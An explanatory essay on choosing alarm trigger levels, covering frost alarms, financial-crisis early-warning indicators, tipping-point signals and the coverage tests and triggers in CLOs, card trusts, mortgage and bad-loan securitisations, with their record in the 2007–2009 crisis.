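Moving from the stricter alarm (60% detection, 1% false alarms) to the original one (80% and 10%) adds 20 points of detection and nine points of false alarms, a slope of about 2.2, which is too low to justify the change. With full compliance, the stricter alarm costs £909,000 and the original costs £970,000. But if 10% of nights brought frost, the required slope would fall to about 0.5 and the original alarm would be much better. A grower who moves to a colder valley should therefore lower her trigger level, even if her trees, covers and instruments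 are the same.

Researchers often choose the point nearest the top-left corner of the ROC curve. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a review of warnings for climate tipping points, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) call this the optimal choice, though they add that the errors can be weighted by cost. This rule would give the grower the more expensive alarm. It is a reasonable default when the costs are unknown, but it treats a percentage point of misses as roughly interchangeable with a percentage point of false alarms, which is seldom true for rare losses.

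Du Plessis and colleagues also insist on a time horizon. Nobody can show that a prediction of collapse at an unspecified date was wrong. Setting a horizon also fixes the base rate, since a loss with a 2% chance of starting this year has a much higher chance of starting within ten years. The horizon has to be longer than the response time.

### Warning of financial crises

Financial supervisors have applied these ideas to a rare, expensive loss that takes years to build up. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart studied 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. They gave each indicator a trigger level and counted a signal as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months. Kaminsky and Reinhart later applied the method to banking crises.

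The study ranked indicators by their noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate, with both rates calculated as shares of months. The real exchange rate, a currency's value adjusted for inflation at home and abroad, had the lowest and therefore best ratio, at 0.19. It signalled in about 25% of the months in the two years before a crisis and about 5% of other months. A crisis followed within two years of roughly 28% of all months, compared with about two-thirds of the months with a signal.

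The ratio of the false-alarm rate to the detection rate measures how much a signal should change a supervisor's mind. Dividing the prior odds of a crisis by this ratio gives the odds after a signal, so a ratio of 0.2 multiplies the odds by five. But the ratio is a poor guide to setting the threshold, because an alarm that hardly ever sounds can score well. An alarm with 20% detection and 3% false alarms misses four crises in five, yet its ratio of 0.15 is better than the 0.25 of an alarm with 80% detection and 20% false alarms.

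Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken dealt with this in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles* (2011), which covered 18 OECD countries from 1970 to 2007. They gave the policymaker a loss function:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

The weight θ is how much the policymaker minds missing a crisis compared with raising a false alarm. Ignoring every signal gives a loss of θ, and acting all the time gives 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if its loss is lower than both. At θ = 0.5, the alarm that catches 80% of crises has a loss of 0.2. The one that rarely sounds has a loss of about 0.42, barely better than the 0.5 from having no indicator. Global measures of money and credit were among the best-performing indicators tested.

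Both errors in the formula are rates, so θ has to reflect the base rate as well as the costs. The fact that a crisis costs much more than a false alarm is therefore not enough to justify setting θ close to 1. For the fruit grower, a missed frost costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, but the θ that matches her costs is only 0.28 because frost is rare. Peter Sarlin corrected for this in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems* (2013) by separating preferences from the frequency of crises.

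### The credit gap

The best-known banking indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe tested an early version in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002), using annual data for 34 countries from 1960 to 1999. A gap of about four percentage points signalled nearly 80% of banking crises a year ahead and gave false signals about 18% of the time. If a crisis begins in 3% of years, an alarm with those error rates means there is only about a 12% chance that a crisis will follow. That justifies a modest precaution, such as asking banks for somewhat more capital, but hardly justifies halting lending.

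The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, adopted the gap in its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The buffer is extra capital that banks build up during credit booms and that supervisors release in a downturn. The guidance sets the buffer at zero while the gap is below two percentage points, then raises it in a straight line to a maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches ten. The suggested buffer for a gap of six points is therefore 1.25%.

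Using two levels reduces the harm from a false alarm, since a gap of three points calls for only a small buffer. Because banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, the Committee wanted the gap to pass the lower level at least two to three years before a crisis. It also wanted the upper level to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before the major banking crises in the record.

In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2014), Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius used data for 26 economies from 1980 to compare ten indicators by their AUC at each horizon from five years before a crisis to just before it. They wanted signals at least a year and a half ahead. They also wanted the signals to remain steady as the crisis approached, because policymakers hesitate to act on an alarm that comes and goes.

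The credit gap did best at longer horizons, but the debt service ratio, which compares borrowers' interest and repayments with their income, did better within about two years of a crisis. This makes sense because people can keep borrowing for years before they struggle to make the payments. The ratio's signal comes rather late for the buffer, since a signal one year ahead leaves time only for the notice period. A supervisor can use the gap to decide when to start building capital, and the ratio to decide whether to build it faster or prepare for failures.

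Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), found that later revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because the trend at the end of a series changes once more data arrive. Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis replied in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (2014) that a supervisor needs the gap to predict crises, whatever a later estimate of the trend may show. That is a good answer as far as prediction goes, because the tests used only the data available at the time of each reading, but it doesn't help a supervisor explain why last year's gap has disappeared after a revision.

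In *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* (2011), Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected that the credit-to-GDP gap tends to move against GDP growth. Because GDP is the ratio's denominator, a recession can push the gap up and signal a need for more capital when banks are least able to raise it. The remaining problem is that past credit levels affect the trend for a long time. Suppose a boom takes credit from 100% to 160% of GDP and pulls the trend up to 150%, and a crisis then cuts credit to 120%. If the trend stays at 150%, credit has to rise by 32 percentage points of GDP before the gap reaches two points, so a rapid new boom could run for years without a signal.

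National authorities now treat the gap as one input among several, and some build the buffer without waiting for a signal. The Bank of England set the UK buffer at 2% from July 2023, a level it considers right for ordinary conditions, although the UK gap was well below zero. This approach makes sense if a moderate buffer costs little compared with a crisis and the signals are unreliable. It also removes the risk of having no buffer to release when a shock comes without a credit boom, as the pandemic did.

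### What another month of evidence costs

All these alarms judge the latest reading. A supervisor can also let weak evidence accumulate, as E. S. Page proposed for factory inspection in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up how far each reading exceeds an allowance k and never lets the total fall below zero:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + reading − k)

S is a running total of each reading minus a fixed allowance, and it returns to 0 whenever it would turn negative. The alarm sounds when S passes a level h. Suppose monthly readings normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and trouble would raise the average to 1. The best allowance is then 0.5, halfway between the two averages. With readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8, 0.3 and 1.9, S goes 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6, 2.4, 3.8. If h is 3, the alarm sounds in the sixth month, although no single reading was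 extraordinary.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer and correct ones later. When false alarms are rare, the average delay after trouble begins is approximately:

delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) ÷ information per period

Information here means how strongly a reading taken during trouble supports "trouble" over "normal" on average, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. For a shift of one standard deviation, it is 0.5 a month. If the designer accepts one false alarm in ten years, or 120 months, the delay is ln(120)/0.5, or about 9.6 months. This approximation overstates the delay when false alarms are this frequent, and a more exact calculation gives an h of about 3 and an average delay of about 6.4 months. A trigger based only on the latest reading would take about 12 months for the same rate of false alarms.

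Halving the number of false alarms, from one in 10 years to one in 20, adds only about 1.4 months to the delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the time between false alarms. A weak signal lengthens the delay far more: if trouble moves the average by half a standard deviation, the information falls to an eighth of a unit a month and the formula gives a delay of 38 months. So a designer with a slow alarm can usually shorten the delay more by using a better measure, or by taking more frequent readings if their errors are independent, than by accepting more false alarms.

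### Smoothing and the Sahm rule

Sahm's three-month average is a simpler way to accumulate evidence. If unemployment jumps by 0.6 points for one month and then falls back, the average rises by only 0.2 points and the trigger does not fire. If unemployment climbs steadily, the average runs one month behind the latest figure. A six-month average would be steadier, but it would run two and a half months behind.

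The smoothing did not prevent the false alarm of July 2024, because unemployment had been rising for months. The indicator reached 0.57 in August, fell to 0.50 in September and was below the trigger level by October. After the alarm, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by one percentage point between September and December. The cuts may have supported jobs in 2025, but they probably don't explain the indicator's quick fall, because rate cuts usually take many months to affect employment and the indicator was back below 0.50 within weeks of the first one.

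A stricter rule that required four months at or above 0.50 would have avoided this false alarm, because the indicator stayed there for only three. But it would also delay every correct alarm by three months, on top of the three that Sahm's trigger already takes on average. The recession of 1980 lasted six months and that of 2020 only two, so payments released under the stricter rule might have started after both were over.

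The record is also too short to show how reliable the rule is. If all nine recessions since 1960 set it off, and 1976 and 2024 are the only false alarms, then nine of its 11 firings (82%) were correct. If the firings are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true figure runs from about 52% to 95%. Any figure in that range justifies an action with a C/(eL) of 10%, so a government considering one can ignore the uncertainty. If C/(eL) is 70%, 11 firings are too few to show whether acting is justified.

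### Error rates for tipping-point signals

Records for lakes, fisheries and ice sheets are usually even shorter. Researchers often look for the rising variance and autocorrelation that accompany critical slowing down, but for years they seldom reported how often these signals were wrong. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated the error rates for three datasets: a simulated population with 40 readings, a laboratory population of water fleas with 16, and an ice-core record of the approach to a glaciation with 121.

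They fitted two models to each dataset, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards collapse, and generated 500 artificial records from each model. They then tested how well a rising trend in variance distinguished the two sets of records. They also tested a likelihood method, which directly compares how well the two models fit a record.

| Dataset | Crashes caught at 5% false alarms: variance | Crashes caught at 5% false alarms: likelihood | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood |
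|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the glaciation, variance caught about 5% of crashes at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An alarm that sounds equally often with and without an approaching crash gives no information, however false alarms and missed warnings are weighed. The likelihood method did much better, but the test favoured it because the artificial records came from the same two models that it compares. Boettiger and Hastings call the results a best case for both methods.

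In the simulated population, the likelihood method is far better for a user who can tolerate only 5% false alarms, but variance is slightly better for one who must catch 90% of crashes. The two ROC curves cross, so the better measure depends on how much harm false alarms and missed crashes would each do to the user. The paper also criticises the scientific habit of fixing false positives at 5%, which in this setting amounts to preferring a missed catastrophe to a false alarm.

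Testing the signals on past collapses may also exaggerate how well they work. In a companion study, *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in a constant environment and selected 266 that had died out by chance. Nothing had been pushing these populations towards a tipping point, yet they were more likely than the survivors to show rising variance and autocorrelation. To collapse by chance, a population has to make an unusually long run away from its normal size, and in hindsight that run looks like a warning.

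The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a courtroom error in which a prosecutor treats the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that the accused is innocent. An analyst who studies only collapsed systems makes a similar mistake, because they learn how often a signal precedes a collapse but not how often it appears when no collapse follows. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the point to large chance swings after which the system returns to normal, since these also raise the variance. A fair test therefore needs records from systems that did not collapse. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend simulated records for the climate, where real examples are scarce.

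A well-tested signal may not work in another system. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, collect models in which variance falls before a population collapses, although the usual warning sign is a rise. The same reading can therefore indicate danger in one lake but not in another, so the designer has to understand how the system might fail before choosing the measure.

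### A threshold that has to keep moving

When the pressure on a system changes quickly, the best trigger level may change over time. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, studied this in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. They added fresh water at an increasing rate for 100 years, held the rate steady for 300 and then reduced it to zero over 200. The rate stayed below the level at which a slow increase would have caused a collapse, but with random variation, some runs collapsed and others recovered.

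They compared 100 runs that collapsed with 100 safe runs. The return rate, the speed of recovery that critical slowing down reduces, was no better than chance at any stage. With its threshold set to catch at least 95% of collapses, it correctly identified fewer than about 20% of the safe runs as safe most of the time. North Atlantic salinity did much better. It was uninformative after 100 years, improved over the next two centuries, and separated the two groups almost perfectly by year 400, when the fresh water began to decrease.

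But the best threshold for salinity shifted during the run, and a fixed threshold performed much worse than a moving one until the fresh water began to decrease. The researchers' own indicator measures the distance between the system's current state and the boundary that divides runs heading for collapse from those heading for recovery. Its best threshold stayed close to zero, so a fixed trigger worked nearly as well as a moving one, which is an advantage when people have to agree on a rule in advance. However, the researchers needed the model's equations and the whole future course of the fresh water to calculate the boundary, and nobody has either for the real ocean. Half the test runs collapsed, so a user who expected collapse to be rare would need a stricter threshold than the one the researchers call optimal.

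### What people do when the alarm is silent

An alarm also changes behaviour when it doesn't sound. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues) models a manager who does not know where a tipping point lies. An indicator rises as the system approaches that point, and the manager gets a warning if the indicator passes a trigger value. If no warning comes, the manager reasonably concludes that the tipping point is probably further away, and may push the system harder. Better information can therefore increase the risk of crossing the tipping point.

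In the frost example, the chance of a loss fell from 2% to 0.45% when the alarm stayed silent. A fishing authority with an equally good alarm, and willing to accept a 2% risk, could respond to silence by raising quotas until the risk was back at 2%. The larger catch may make this a sensible use of the alarm, but collapse would be no less likely, even if people had counted on the alarm to reduce that risk.

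The trigger level and the response to each signal therefore have to be chosen together. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025) find in *Early warning systems* that the best design depends on the size of the possible damage and the decision-maker's attitude to risk. Two authorities watching the same fishery with the same indicator could rightly choose different trigger levels if only one has another source of income.

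## How structured finance triggers divert cash and defer interest

In a collateralised loan obligation, or CLO, the investors agree on the trigger levels and the response to each before the deal begins. When a test fails, the trustee redirects the cash as the contract requires, and nobody has to decide whether the warning is sound.

### The order of payments

A CLO is a company set up to own a pool of loans, usually to several hundred businesses with weak credit ratings. It raises the money by selling several classes of notes, plus a bottom layer called equity. A manager chooses the loans and can usually trade them for about the first five years. Every quarter the trustee distributes the borrowers' interest in a fixed order, known as the waterfall, starting with the senior classes and leaving whatever remains for the equity. Losses fall on the equity first, then on the note classes from the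 most junior to the most senior.

Scaled up to $500m of loans, the typical US deal in S&P Global Ratings' *BSL CLO Primer* (2025) looks like this:

| Class | Rating | Amount | Interest above the benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AAA | $320m | 1.36% |
| B | AA | $60m | 1.73% |
| C | A | $30m | 1.98% |
| D | BBB | $30m | 3.01% |
| E | BB | $20m | 5.90% |
| Equity | none | $40m | whatever is left |

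The loans pay 3.5 points above the same benchmark, which is more than the notes cost on average, and the equity investors receive the difference. The CLO is in default if it misses an interest payment on class A or B, but it can postpone interest payments on classes C, D and E, which is called interest deferral. It adds the postponed amount to the principal of that class, and the amount earns interest until the CLO pays it.

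### One payment date

The overcollateralisation test compares the loans with the notes they must support. For class D, the ratio is:

adjusted value of the loans ÷ (class A + class B + class C + class D)

The adjusted value counts most loans at face value, the amount the borrowers owe, and loans in trouble at less. At the start the ratio is 500/440, or 113.6%. Suppose the trigger level is 108% and loans with a face value of $40m default. The trustee counts them at $12m, so the adjusted value falls to $472m and the ratio to 107.3%, and the test fails.

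Which classes lose their payment when a test fails depends on where the test sits in the waterfall. The trustee pays fees and the interest on classes A and B, then applies a joint test for those two classes. It then pays class C's interest and applies the class C test, and continues in the same order down the remaining classes. If the class D test fails, class D still receives its interest because that payment comes before the test, but class E can lose its payment because it comes after.

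If the benchmark rate is 4% and fees take $0.5m a quarter, the quarter's interest goes as follows:

| $m | Before the defaults | After the defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Interest received | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Fees and expenses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interest on classes A to D | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Repayment of class A | 0 | 2.0 |
| Interest on class E | 0.5 | 0 (deferred) |
| Equity | 2.3 | 0 |

To pass the test again, the CLO has to repay about $3m of class A, which would bring classes A to D down to $437m (472/1.08). It has only $2m of spare interest this quarter, so repaying that amount from interest alone takes two payment dates.

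At the second date, about $1m completes the cure and class E starts receiving interest again. Equity still gets nothing, because class E has its own test. The trigger for that test is 105% in S&P Global Ratings' example, and the ratio here, with class E included, is only about 103%. To pass, the CLO would have to repay about $11m of notes in total. If no more loans default, repaying that much from interest alone would take seven payment dates, or nearly two years. Class E's deferred interest adds slightly to the time, because it increases the amount of notes that the loans have to cover.

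Loan repayments also help, but much less per dollar than interest. Creditflux's *Understanding the tests*, a chapter of an industry guide, explains that after a failed test the CLO must use the principal it receives to pay down notes instead of buying new loans. That cash already counts towards the adjusted value, so paying it out reduces both sides of the ratio. Curing the class D test this way would take $40m, compared with $3m from interest. A CLO with little spare interest therefore responds slowly, even if its test fails early.

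The interest coverage test compares the interest coming in, after fees, with the interest due on the notes. A failure diverts cash in the same way. In the example, the ratio for classes A to D falls only from 145% to 133%, which is still comfortable, because a default removes just that loan's share of the income. The overcollateralisation ratio reflects the expected loss of principal all at once, and S&P Global Ratings reports that it has been much more likely to fail in hard times than the interest coverage ratio. The interest test is useful when a pool keeps its value but earns too little to pay the noteholders.

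A third test, the interest diversion test, fails earlier and has milder consequences. Its trigger level is usually half a point to a point above that of the most junior overcollateralisation test, and it normally applies only while the manager can still reinvest. When it fails, the CLO buys more loans with up to half of the interest left after paying all the notes. Suppose only $20m of loans had defaulted and the trustee counted them at $6m. The class E ratio would be 105.7%, high enough to pass a 105% coverage test but too low to pass a 106% diversion test. Buying another $1.6m of loans would cure the failure. No noteholder would miss a payment, and much of the remaining interest would still reach the equity.

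Other tests only limit what the manager can buy and don't divert any cash. If the pool's average credit quality falls below the agreed standard, for example, the manager can't buy assets that would lower it further.

### When prices fall and nobody defaults

Suppose the market price of the loans in the healthy pool fell to 80 cents on the dollar, but no borrower defaulted and no rating agency downgraded a loan. The pool would fetch $400m, which is $40m less than the CLO owes to classes A to D. Its ratio would still be 113.6%, and the equity investors would still receive their usual payment.

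Ignoring prices makes sense because a CLO has borrowed for years ahead and doesn't have to sell when prices are low, and a loan that trades at 80 cents on the dollar today may still repay in full. Creditflux reports that most loans traded below 85 cents at one point in the 2008 slump, and that many of the cheap loans managers bought after the crisis soon recovered. A trigger on market value would probably have cut off payments to junior investors in many CLOs because of losses that never happened.

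The drawback is that the ratio can stay unchanged while buyers and sellers of the same loans already expect defaults. Investors who want to track those expectations calculate a separate ratio using market values. PGIM's *CLOs Uncovered* (2026) put the average market-value coverage of US BB notes at roughly 105% in May 2026. The class E test in S&P Global Ratings' example fires at 105%, but a market-value ratio at that level does not divert any cash.

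### Counting weak loans at less than face value

The adjustments to face value bring some of this information into the test. Their details decide how early it fires.

The trustee usually counts a defaulted loan at its market price or the recovery that a rating agency assumes, whichever is lower, so the definition of default matters. Fitch Ratings' *U.S. CLO Indenture Features Explained* (2023) reviewed 279 deals from January 2021 to May 2023. At least three-quarters treated a loan as defaulted once its borrower defaulted on another debt of equal or higher rank, even if the borrower had not missed a payment to the CLO. But at least three-quarters also allowed a delay between the start of bankruptcy proceedings and the default label, and Fitch Ratings notes that the tests look artificially better during that delay.

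The assumed recovery can also be too low. Janus Henderson's *Payment waterfall mechanics for CLOs* gives 60% to 70% as the common range for past recoveries on defaulted loans. The trustee in the example counted the defaulted loans at 30%. If they eventually returned 65%, the CLO would recover $26m instead of $12m, and using that figure would have raised the ratio to 110.5%, a pass. Even so, the trigger would have cost the equity investors fairly little. The diverted cash paid down debt that ranks ahead of the equity, so they should recover much of it at the end. They lose the use of the money in the meantime and some cheap borrowing, since class A pays the lowest rate.

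Early CLOs adjusted only for defaults. Investors soon worried that a manager could fill the pool with loans that were about to default, so contracts began to include a rule for loans rated CCC or lower, the ratings just above default. Most CLOs of large, widely traded loans can count CCC loans at face value up to 7.5% of the pool. The trustee counts the excess at market price and assigns the lowest-priced loans to it first. CLOs of loans to smaller companies usually have a higher limit, 17.5% or more.

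S&P Global Ratings works through an example year in which this rule causes a test to fail. A CLO starts with $400m of loans, and 5% of them default, with an assumed recovery of 40%. Another 10% have CCC ratings, so the excess is $10m, which trades at 70 cents on the dollar. The defaults reduce the value by $12m and the CCC rule reduces it by another $3m, leaving an adjusted value of $385m. The class E ratio is then 104.6%, and the test fails. It would have passed at 105.4% without the CCC rule.

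Market prices count for these loans only after a rating agency has downgraded enough of the pool. The test therefore trips earlier than a count of defaults would, but later than a price signal if downgrades are slow. The timing also depends on which rating the contract uses. Most of the deals that Fitch Ratings reviewed based the CCC adjustment on Moody's rating of the individual loan, which is typically higher than its rating of the borrower because the loan is secured by collateral. A borrower can therefore fall to the equivalent of CCC while its loan still counts at face value.

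The third adjustment covers loans bought at a discount. If a manager sells a loan at face value and uses the money to buy two loans of the same size at 50 cents on the dollar, the face value from that money doubles. The ratio rises, although the new loans may be much riskier. After a wave of defaults in the early 2000s, noteholders accused managers of doing this. Under the rule that followed, a loan bought below about 85 cents on the dollar counts at its purchase price rather than its face value.

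That rule worked badly in 2008, when nearly every loan was priced below 85 cents and managers had to apply the discount to almost any loan they bought. Some later contracts measure the discount against a loan index instead, and others let a manager swap one cheap loan for another at a similar price and count the new one at face value. Most deals also count loans that mature after the notes at a reduced value, because the CLO might have to sell them at a bad time.

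### How the levels are set at closing

The distance between a ratio at closing and its trigger level is the cushion. It is easier to judge as a loss on the loans. These are the levels in S&P Global Ratings' example, with the size of loss that would fire each test and the loss at which the loans would no longer cover the notes:

| Test | Ratio at closing | Trigger level | Loss that fires the test | Loss at which cover runs out |
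|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 131.6% | 123% | 6.5% | 24% |
| C | 122.0% | 115% | 5.7% | 18% |
| D | 113.6% | 109% | 4.1% | 12% |
| E | 108.7% | 105% | 3.4% | 8% |

All four tests use the same adjusted value, so their trigger levels determine the order in which they fail. The class E test fails first, after a loss of 3.4%, and equity investors stop receiving cash while every noteholder still receives interest. If losses reach 4.1%, class E also stops receiving interest. The senior investors have by far the widest margin between the first diversion of cash and a loss of their own. Octus (2026) found the expected order in practice. All 11 CLOs that had failed any of these tests so far that year had failed the class E test, and six had also failed the class D test.

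The parties negotiate the trigger levels, since no formula determines how large the cushion should be. A smaller cushion protects noteholders sooner but cuts off payments to equity investors more often, and the deal can't be done without those investors. The rating agencies test whether the resulting structure supports the ratings.

S&P Global Ratings tests each class of notes with two models. One estimates the share of loans that could default under the economic stress that the class's rating must withstand. The other runs the cash through the waterfall, including the coverage tests, to find the highest share of defaults the class can survive while receiving its interest on time and its principal eventually. In one sample deal, the AAA notes had to survive defaults of 57.9% and could survive 62.7%, while the BB- notes had to survive 29.3% and could survive 32.4%. If a class fell short, the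 arranger could add junior notes or equity beneath it, or raise a trigger level so that cash reached the senior notes sooner.

The runs vary both the number and the timing of defaults. Early defaults make the tests fail while most of the loans' interest is still to come, so there is plenty of cash to divert. Late defaults are more dangerous because the tests pass for years and the spare interest goes to the equity investors, so it isn't available when the losses arrive. Raising the trigger level does little to prevent this, because the pool is healthy during those years.

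US CLOs that issue single-B notes, a class F below class E, generally have no overcollateralisation test for them. Sergio Grasso, in *The leakage out to subordinated notes*, argues that this weakens every class, because a class F test would start repaying senior notes earlier. He estimates the lost protection at 2.5% to 3% of the CLO's outstanding amount. Omitting the test immediately benefits equity investors, who avoid a diversion of cash, and managers, who keep their junior fees. Grasso points out that the same investors often buy both class F and the equity, which would explain why class F buyers accept the omission. It doesn't explain why senior investors accept it, and he finds no difference in price between deals with and without the test.

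Deferral can also look like bad news to investors ranked below the senior classes. KBRA's *Structured Credit Trend Watch* (2026) reports that the agency considered downgrading a middle-ranking class mainly because the mechanisms protecting the senior classes had made it defer interest. The trigger was working as designed, but it left investors in that class without their income.

### Credit cards

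Triggers in other kinds of deal use different measures, each with its own delay. In a credit-card trust, investors hold notes backed by card balances. Cardholders repay those balances within months, so for most of the deal's life the trust uses their repayments to buy new balances. If the pool deteriorates, early amortisation stops the purchases and sends the repayments to the noteholders instead.

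The usual measure is excess spread, which is card income minus note interest, the servicing fee and credit losses. In JPMorgan Chase's *Chase Issuance Trust Historical Trust Performance* (2026), the annualised figures for September 2025 were 23.76% − 4.75% − 1.50% − 1.68%, which leaves 15.83%. The trigger usually fires when the three-month average falls below zero. The Chase trust's average was 16.15%, so credit losses would have to rise about tenfold to bring it to zero if nothing else changed.

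This trigger acts late because US banks generally write off a card balance only after 180 days of missed payments, and the three-month average adds about another month. Overdue balances, which the trust publishes, would give an earlier signal. In September 2025, 0.85% of its balances were at least 30 days late, and almost half of those were at least 90 days late. Losses were running at 1.68% a year, so most of the overdue balances would probably be written off.

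A late trigger can still work here because the response is fast. Chase's cardholders were repaying about 49% of their balances each month, which could return the noteholders' principal in a little over two months. However, repayments slow down in the same conditions that fire the trigger. For its AAA stress on American Express's card trust, S&P Global Ratings assumes that the monthly payment rate falls from about 51% to 12.5% while annual losses reach 30%. Repaying the notes would then take at least eight months, and the pool would lose money throughout. A designer who measured the response time in a normal year would set the trigger level much too low.

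Under the filing *Early Redemption of Notes*, an early redemption event obliges the trust to redeem the affected card notes ahead of schedule. The scheduled date is generally 24 months before the notes' legal maturity, so investors can also receive their principal somewhat late without the trust being in default.

### Mortgages

A mortgage takes far longer to produce a loss. After the borrower stops paying, the lender must foreclose and sell the house, which can take a year or more. US subprime mortgage deals of the 2000s therefore often combined a delinquency trigger with a loss trigger. Senior noteholders typically received all the principal for the first three years. After that, junior noteholders could receive a share, but only if the deal passed both tests.

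The delinquency trigger compares seriously overdue loans, usually those at least 60 days late, with the protection beneath the senior notes. If junior notes and other protection equal 40% of the pool, for instance, the trigger level might be two-fifths of that, or 16% of the pool. Overdue loans rise many months before losses do, but some of the overdue borrowers will recover.

The cumulative-loss trigger compares total losses since closing with a schedule, which might allow 3% of the original pool by the end of year three and 6% by the end of year six. It rarely gives a false alarm because it counts losses that have already happened, but by then many more may be on the way. Because the total never falls, a deal that has exceeded its schedule can pass again only if the permitted level rises faster than the losses, whereas a delinquency trigger releases when borrowers catch up. If either trigger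 fires, the junior noteholders' share of principal goes to the senior noteholders.

### Italian bad-loan deals

Italian banks have sold large pools of defaulted loans, often with a state guarantee on the senior notes. Because the loans have already defaulted, a default test would be useless. Investors depend on how much a specialist servicer can collect, mostly through the courts and by selling property, so the trigger compares cumulative collections, after costs, with the servicer's original business plan. If collections fall below a set share of the plan, commonly 90%, interest on the mezzanine (middle-ranking) notes is paid only after senior principal until collections catch up or the senior notes have been repaid.

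Many deals add a second ratio that compares the present value of collections on loans the servicer has finished working on with what the plan expected from them. Without it, a servicer could keep up with the plan for a while by settling loans quickly for too little, and the shortfall would appear only when few loans were left.

The main ratio uses cumulative totals, which keeps it steady when collections depend on irregular court dates but also makes it slow to reflect a decline. Suppose the plan expects €100m a year and the servicer collects €110m in each of the first three years, then only €55m a year. The ratio is still 96% at the end of year four and falls to 88% at the end of year five, two years after the decline began. Until then, the mezzanine investors receive their interest in full, with money that could have repaid the senior notes.

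## How structured finance triggers performed under stress

In 2007 and 2008, collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) that held mortgage bonds collapsed much faster. These CDOs had the same layers of notes as CLOs, which are another kind of CDO, and similar coverage tests. But instead of company loans, they mostly held lower-rated notes from other deals, which depended on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit).

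### Mortgage CDOs in 2007 and 2008

*Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identified 727 of these CDOs, issued between 1999 and 2007 and worth $641bn in total. It estimated that investors would lose $420bn of principal, or 65%, and 71% of that loss had already occurred by March 2011. Even the most senior AAA notes lost 55% on average, while junior AAA notes lost 80% and notes rated below AAA lost more than 90%.

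The triggers fired, and analysts at Moody's explained how in the trade publication GlobalCapital. When a rating agency downgraded a bond far enough, many CDOs had to count it at less than face value. In CDOs of BBB-rated bonds, the usual reduction was 10% for a bond downgraded to BB, 20% at B and 50% at CCC. Enough downgrades made a coverage test fail, which diverted cash to the senior notes. Further downgrades could cause an event of default, which typically occurred when the adjusted value of the assets fell below the face value of the senior notes. The senior investors then took control and could leave the CDO running, demand early repayment or sell the assets.

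Suppose a CDO holds $500m of BBB bonds and owes $375m on its AAA notes, and the agencies downgrade $100m of the bonds to BB, $100m to B and $200m to CCC. The remaining BBB bonds still count as $100m, but the BB bonds now count as $90m, the B bonds as $80m and the CCC bonds as $100m, which makes $370m in total. That is less than the CDO owes on the AAA notes, so it is in default, although every bond may still be paying interest.

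Ratings fell late and then very quickly. House prices began to decline in 2006, but Moody's announced downgrades of subprime bonds on 10 July 2007, the same day S&P put 612 classes of them under review. By 13 February, apparently of 2008, 98 S&P-rated CDOs had reached an event of default, according to the news report *CDOs of ABSs reach events of default*. All dated from 2006 or 2007. For scale, Cordell and colleagues count 386 mortgage CDOs from those two years.

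Seven months include two or three quarterly payment dates. Before its defaults, the example CLO with $500m of loans had about $2.8m of spare interest a quarter, or 2.2% of the pool a year. A mortgage CDO that could divert cash at the same rate would have raised less than 2% of its pool in three payments. At that rate, covering a 65% loss would have taken 29 years, even if the bonds had kept paying.

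A failed test also sends principal to the senior notes, which can help them more. However, the 514 CDOs still running in March 2011 had repaid only $75.9bn of the $432.6bn they had borrowed, less than a fifth, and that includes repayments that would have happened without any trigger.

### CLOs in the same crisis

In February 2009, Structured Credit Investor (2009), another trade publication, quoted an unnamed investor as saying that most CLOs were still meeting their overcollateralisation tests and that managers were still collecting their fees.

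Loumioti and Vasvari (2019), in *Portfolio performance manipulation in collateralized loan obligations*, found that CLOs reported a failed test in about 12% of monthly reports between 2008 and 2013. On average, 4% of the loans were in default and 7.6% were rated CCC or lower. The average senior ratio was about 129%, so by the test's measure the loans could have lost over a fifth of their value and still covered the senior notes. The failure rate was presumably higher at the worst point, since the 12% averages bad years and good ones. Only 157 of the 6,012 reports in the main sample date from 2008.

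These figures are for CLOs that count healthy loans at face value. A smaller group, market-value CLOs, counted every loan at its market price. Structured Credit Investor (2008) reported in October 2008 that falling loan prices were forcing them to restructure. Only two were left by the end of 2016.

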